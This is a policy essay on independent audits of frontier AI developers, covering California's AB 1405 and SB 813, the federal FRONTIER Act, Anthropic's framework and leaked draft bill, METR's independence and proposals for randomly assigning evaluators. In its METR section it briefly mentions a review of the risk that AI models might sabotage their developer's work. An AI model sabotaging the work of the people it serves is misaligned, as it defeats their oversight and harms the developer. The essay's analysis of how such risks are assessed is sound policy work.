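OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, but they have since disagreed over a bill in Massachusetts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supports the state senate's version, while OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and suggested a requirement like the one in Illinois. Developers therefore do not all want the same audit rules, though OpenAI prefers audits that check compliance but not adequacy.

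### How the Californian texts changed

California's legislature has often considered requiring independent audits and then dropped the requirement. The Assembly committee lists four bills from 2025 from which legislators removed an audit requirement: SB 53, a bill on bias in medical AI, and two on companion chatbots. By July 2026 the state had not enacted any requirement for an independent audit of an AI system.

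The committee found a likely explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations. They wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a field and lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. They wanted auditors with recognised credentials who would face legal consequences for misconduct. That is reasonable, but if legislators wait for the profession to develop before they require audits, few people will have a reason to become auditors.

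AB 1405 and SB 813 try to build the auditing profession first. Under the March 2026 text of AB 1405, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), auditors must register before they carry out any audit that state law requires. They must also describe their procedures to the state in enough detail for an outsider to judge them, and the state publishes the description. They can't have a financial interest in the client beyond the fee. They also can't audit a company that employed them in the previous 12 months, or take a job with a client in the 12 months after the audit.

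These rules deal with shares and jobs but not with repeat business, which was the problem in Gujarat. An auditor could earn its whole income from one developer and still comply with every clause. The auditor delivers its report to the developer and has no general duty to send the state a copy, although the law that requires a particular audit could add that duty. The auditor must follow "widely recognized industry standards", so audits would be weak if the industry's standards were.

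SB 813 changed more. Its first version, in 2025, would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm if a private body had certified them. The version before the committee in July 2026 did not include this defence, and a court could treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. That version would also have created the seven-member commission that the Chamber of Commerce opposed. The commission would have written a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for developers that wanted to show they did substantially better. It would also have decided how IVOs would qualify and when to remove an auditor from the register.

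The signed law looks lighter. The announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes a voluntary framework that starts on 1 January under the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency will set requirements for IVOs' expertise, methods and independence, and convene working groups to help identify safety standards. The announcement doesn't mention a commission or two levels of standards.

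If working groups mainly identify existing standards, organisations that have already written some, such as the largest developers' Frontier Model Forum, will have an advantage. The Chamber had objected to the commission, so the change matches its request. It also matches the committee's July suggestions to rely more on an existing agency or have working groups do the drafting. Without the records from August, it is impossible to tell whether the Chamber or the committee influenced the change, or whether the legislature simply wanted a cheaper scheme.

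Voluntary assessments may attract mainly the developers that expect to do well. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, sees the laws as a first step towards a system where more audits are required or expected, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI also called the laws a step in the right direction, but said it would prefer the federal government to require technical assessments.

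### Licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill separates compliance from adequacy. It would require every large developer to have a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. This would prohibit a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer could still hire a different auditor the next year.

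Very large developers would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A June discussion draft had given both jobs to licensed IVOs. Under the July bill, some companies would have only an unlicensed auditor who checks compliance.

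To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods and how it will keep them up to date. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the IVO is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Developers would lose some control over the method, since an IVO couldn't simply adopt whatever test its client preferred. But they could still choose the licensed IVO with the least demanding plan.

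The IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO compares average outcomes, and a model is expected to bring benefits worth $50 billion but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of the disaster was below 5 percent. Many people would reject a 5 percent chance of such a disaster whatever the benefits. The developer is also best placed to supply a generous estimate of those benefits. The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for assessments, which might limit these problems, but couldn't change the definition in the Act.

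Several clauses would make it harder for a developer to suppress unfavorable findings. An IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about the problems, and the IVO has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. If the IVO decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

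The Secretary could then suspend the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill is stricter on this point than the June draft, which, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet*, contained nothing to prevent a release.

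An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives it a reason to be strict and report every doubt. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might keep its clients for years before anything exposed it. The bill also gives licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct proven by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small organisation might be unable to buy insurance and so refuse the work, but immunity this broad leaves IVOs with little legal liability for carelessness.

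The licensing system would depend on the new office, which would have 180 days to write its rules. The office would need to understand every applicant's methods well enough to reject poor ones. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill does to set that office up. If the office is understaffed, the adequacy finding could become a formality. The Act would also displace state rules on AI audits, and its sponsors name Illinois's SB 315 as one of its targets.

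### Anthropic's June framework and October draft

In 2024 Anthropic argued that industry, governments and academics should experiment with outside testing before anyone fixed the standards for it. By June 2026 it held that "self-assessment is not enough." Its framework would require developers above certain levels of computing power and spending or revenue to hire an independent evaluator within six months. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report (the developer's periodic assessment of the risks that remain after safeguards) and publish a review covering the quality of the developer's reasoning, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed with the conclusions. Apart from confidential details, evaluators could generally publish what they wanted, including complaints about how the company had treated them.

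The framework also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the least demanding and most lenient evaluator. It suggests that agencies could rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. It recommends exploring licences, and government or pooled funding that would make evaluators financially independent of any one developer. These proposals are closer to the Gujarat reform than any of the laws are, but most are phrased as things governments could do or explore.

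The draft bill that leaked in October left these ideas out. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) dates the draft's last edit to 29 September and describes a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations with a $500 million revenue test. According to Hashim, the bill would require outside evaluators but set no standards or licensing for them, and it would let them certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Since the bill would also displace state laws on frontier AI, only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter.

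Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Economic reasoning and the Gujarat results both support this prediction. Under self-certification, no official credential distinguishes a strict evaluator from a lenient one, so the strict evaluator has to persuade a developer to pay for a harder audit that carries no more legal weight than an easy one.

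Critics also objected to the procedure for blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block it, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

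The draft is less of a reversal on this point than it may appear, because the June framework had already listed court enforcement and limits on the agency's own judgement of risk as ways to prevent abuse of power. Anthropic also experienced the alternative that month, when the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models. Hashim thinks this experience explains much of the bill.

Fear of a hostile government could also explain why the draft has no licensing. An administration that decides who may evaluate AI could refuse a licence to anyone who embarrasses it or its allies. That fear is a weaker explanation for why the draft also lacks pooled fees and random assignment of auditors from an openly defined list, because these would give officials much less discretion than licensing does.

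Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said congressional offices had asked what the June framework might look like as a bill, and that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law". He said the aim was to let a court block a dangerous model based on an independent evaluator's assessment, and agreed that the burden of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will revise the text.

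In one promised revision, Cimino wants to make it clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators. If Congress adopted such a clause, California's requirements for IVOs could fill some of the gaps in the federal text. But a developer might be able to choose an evaluator from a state with no requirements, much as carmakers can choose the most convenient approval authority in Europe.

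Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was not satisfied. He argued that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would settle for, and that the evaluator "picked by the lab" might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The second argument is more serious for evidence standards, because even a court with ample power to stop a model can act only on the information it receives, and under this draft the developer would choose the evaluator.

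The leaked draft shows what Anthropic asked for but not what it obtained. It is still unusually good evidence of a developer's priorities, because Anthropic wrote it for a few congressional offices, whereas it wrote the June framework for the public.

### METR and independence without a fee

Ties other than payment can also compromise an auditor. METR, a non-profit that helped develop the idea of safety frameworks, has tested models for several of the largest developers. It has said that some companies gave it computing credits and free access to models, but that it did not accept payment from AI companies for these evaluations. It relies on donations, so a developer that dislikes its findings can't cut its fee.

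The developer can still refuse access next time, and it can attach conditions. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said it had accepted no such condition for the other reports on its website. The disclosure is to METR's credit because it let readers take the condition into account, but they couldn't know whether the prospect of a review had affected how METR wrote the report.

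People also dispute METR's independence because of its staff and its history. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Evaluators and the developers' own safety teams often recruit from the same small group of researchers, who may share assumptions about which risks matter. An evaluator that helped invent safety frameworks may also be slow to conclude that they don't work. On the other hand, someone who has never worked on AI models may not know where to look for problems. METR's reputation also depends on publishing results that outsiders believe.

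Whether METR could serve as an auditor would depend on which of the proposed rules applied. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator must have no financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers must have no major conflicts of interest. METR could probably meet that test. AB 1405's March text would exclude an auditor that the company had recently employed or that had a financial interest in the company beyond the audit fee. The FRONTIER Act would require independence from the AI industry as a whole, and its rules would have to specify whether free computing credits count as industry funding.

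In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the reasoning. The evaluator's duties in the June framework closely resemble METR's work on that review. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised independent evaluators employee-like access. This access makes problems easier to find, but evaluators may spend months working, at the company's invitation, beside the people they have to criticise.

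A legal right of access would help more than a ban on fees. Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act both oblige developers to give auditors the records they need, so a developer couldn't punish a critical auditor by cutting off its access during an audit, though it could still choose a different auditor for the next one.

### Could someone else choose the auditor?

A developer can benefit from choosing its auditor even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five qualified evaluators has a 40 percent chance of finding a developer's safeguards adequate. A developer that picked one at random would have a 40 percent chance of approval. If it could learn all five opinions before hiring anyone, its chance of finding at least one evaluator that approved would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent, assuming the opinions are independent. In practice a developer would know less, but it could learn a lot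 from an evaluator's earlier reports.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an independent clearinghouse for AI evaluations. It could collect a fee from every large developer, keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them at random. Developers would then fund the system without paying any particular evaluator. Someone would still have to decide which evaluators qualify, and developers would have good reason to seek seats on the board.

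Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI than for factories. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many firms that could measure smoke. Only a handful of companies would count as very large under the FRONTIER Act, and few organisations could assess them. With three evaluators on the list, a developer would often get the same one again or already know what to expect from each. A new evaluator may also need months to learn a company's systems. One compromise would be to assign an evaluator at random for three years and forbid the developer to dismiss it. The evaluator could then use what it had learned without fear of losing the contract during that time.

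The re-checks from Gujarat are harder to copy for AI, because engineers can measure the same chimney again but nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's June plan for federal regulation for relying on third-party audits whose methods do not exist yet. Without an accepted method, two honest auditors may reach very different conclusions without either looking wrong.

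A second team could check some parts of an audit. It could run the same hacking tasks on the same version of the model, confirm that the developer had reported every failed run, or try to get past a safeguard that the first auditor had found effective. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one. But it doesn't require a different IVO to do the extra assessment, or require any of these assessments to be done at random, so an auditor might reasonably expect a re-check only after something had gone wrong.

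Government evaluators could do the re-checks, and Anthropic's framework suggests that they might eventually replace private ones. They would depend on politicians rather than developers for their funding, and officials in Washington already worry about pressure on the federal testing centre. Re-checking a random tenth of the private audits would need far fewer government staff than auditing every developer, and it would give the regulator its own record of which auditors tend to miss problems.
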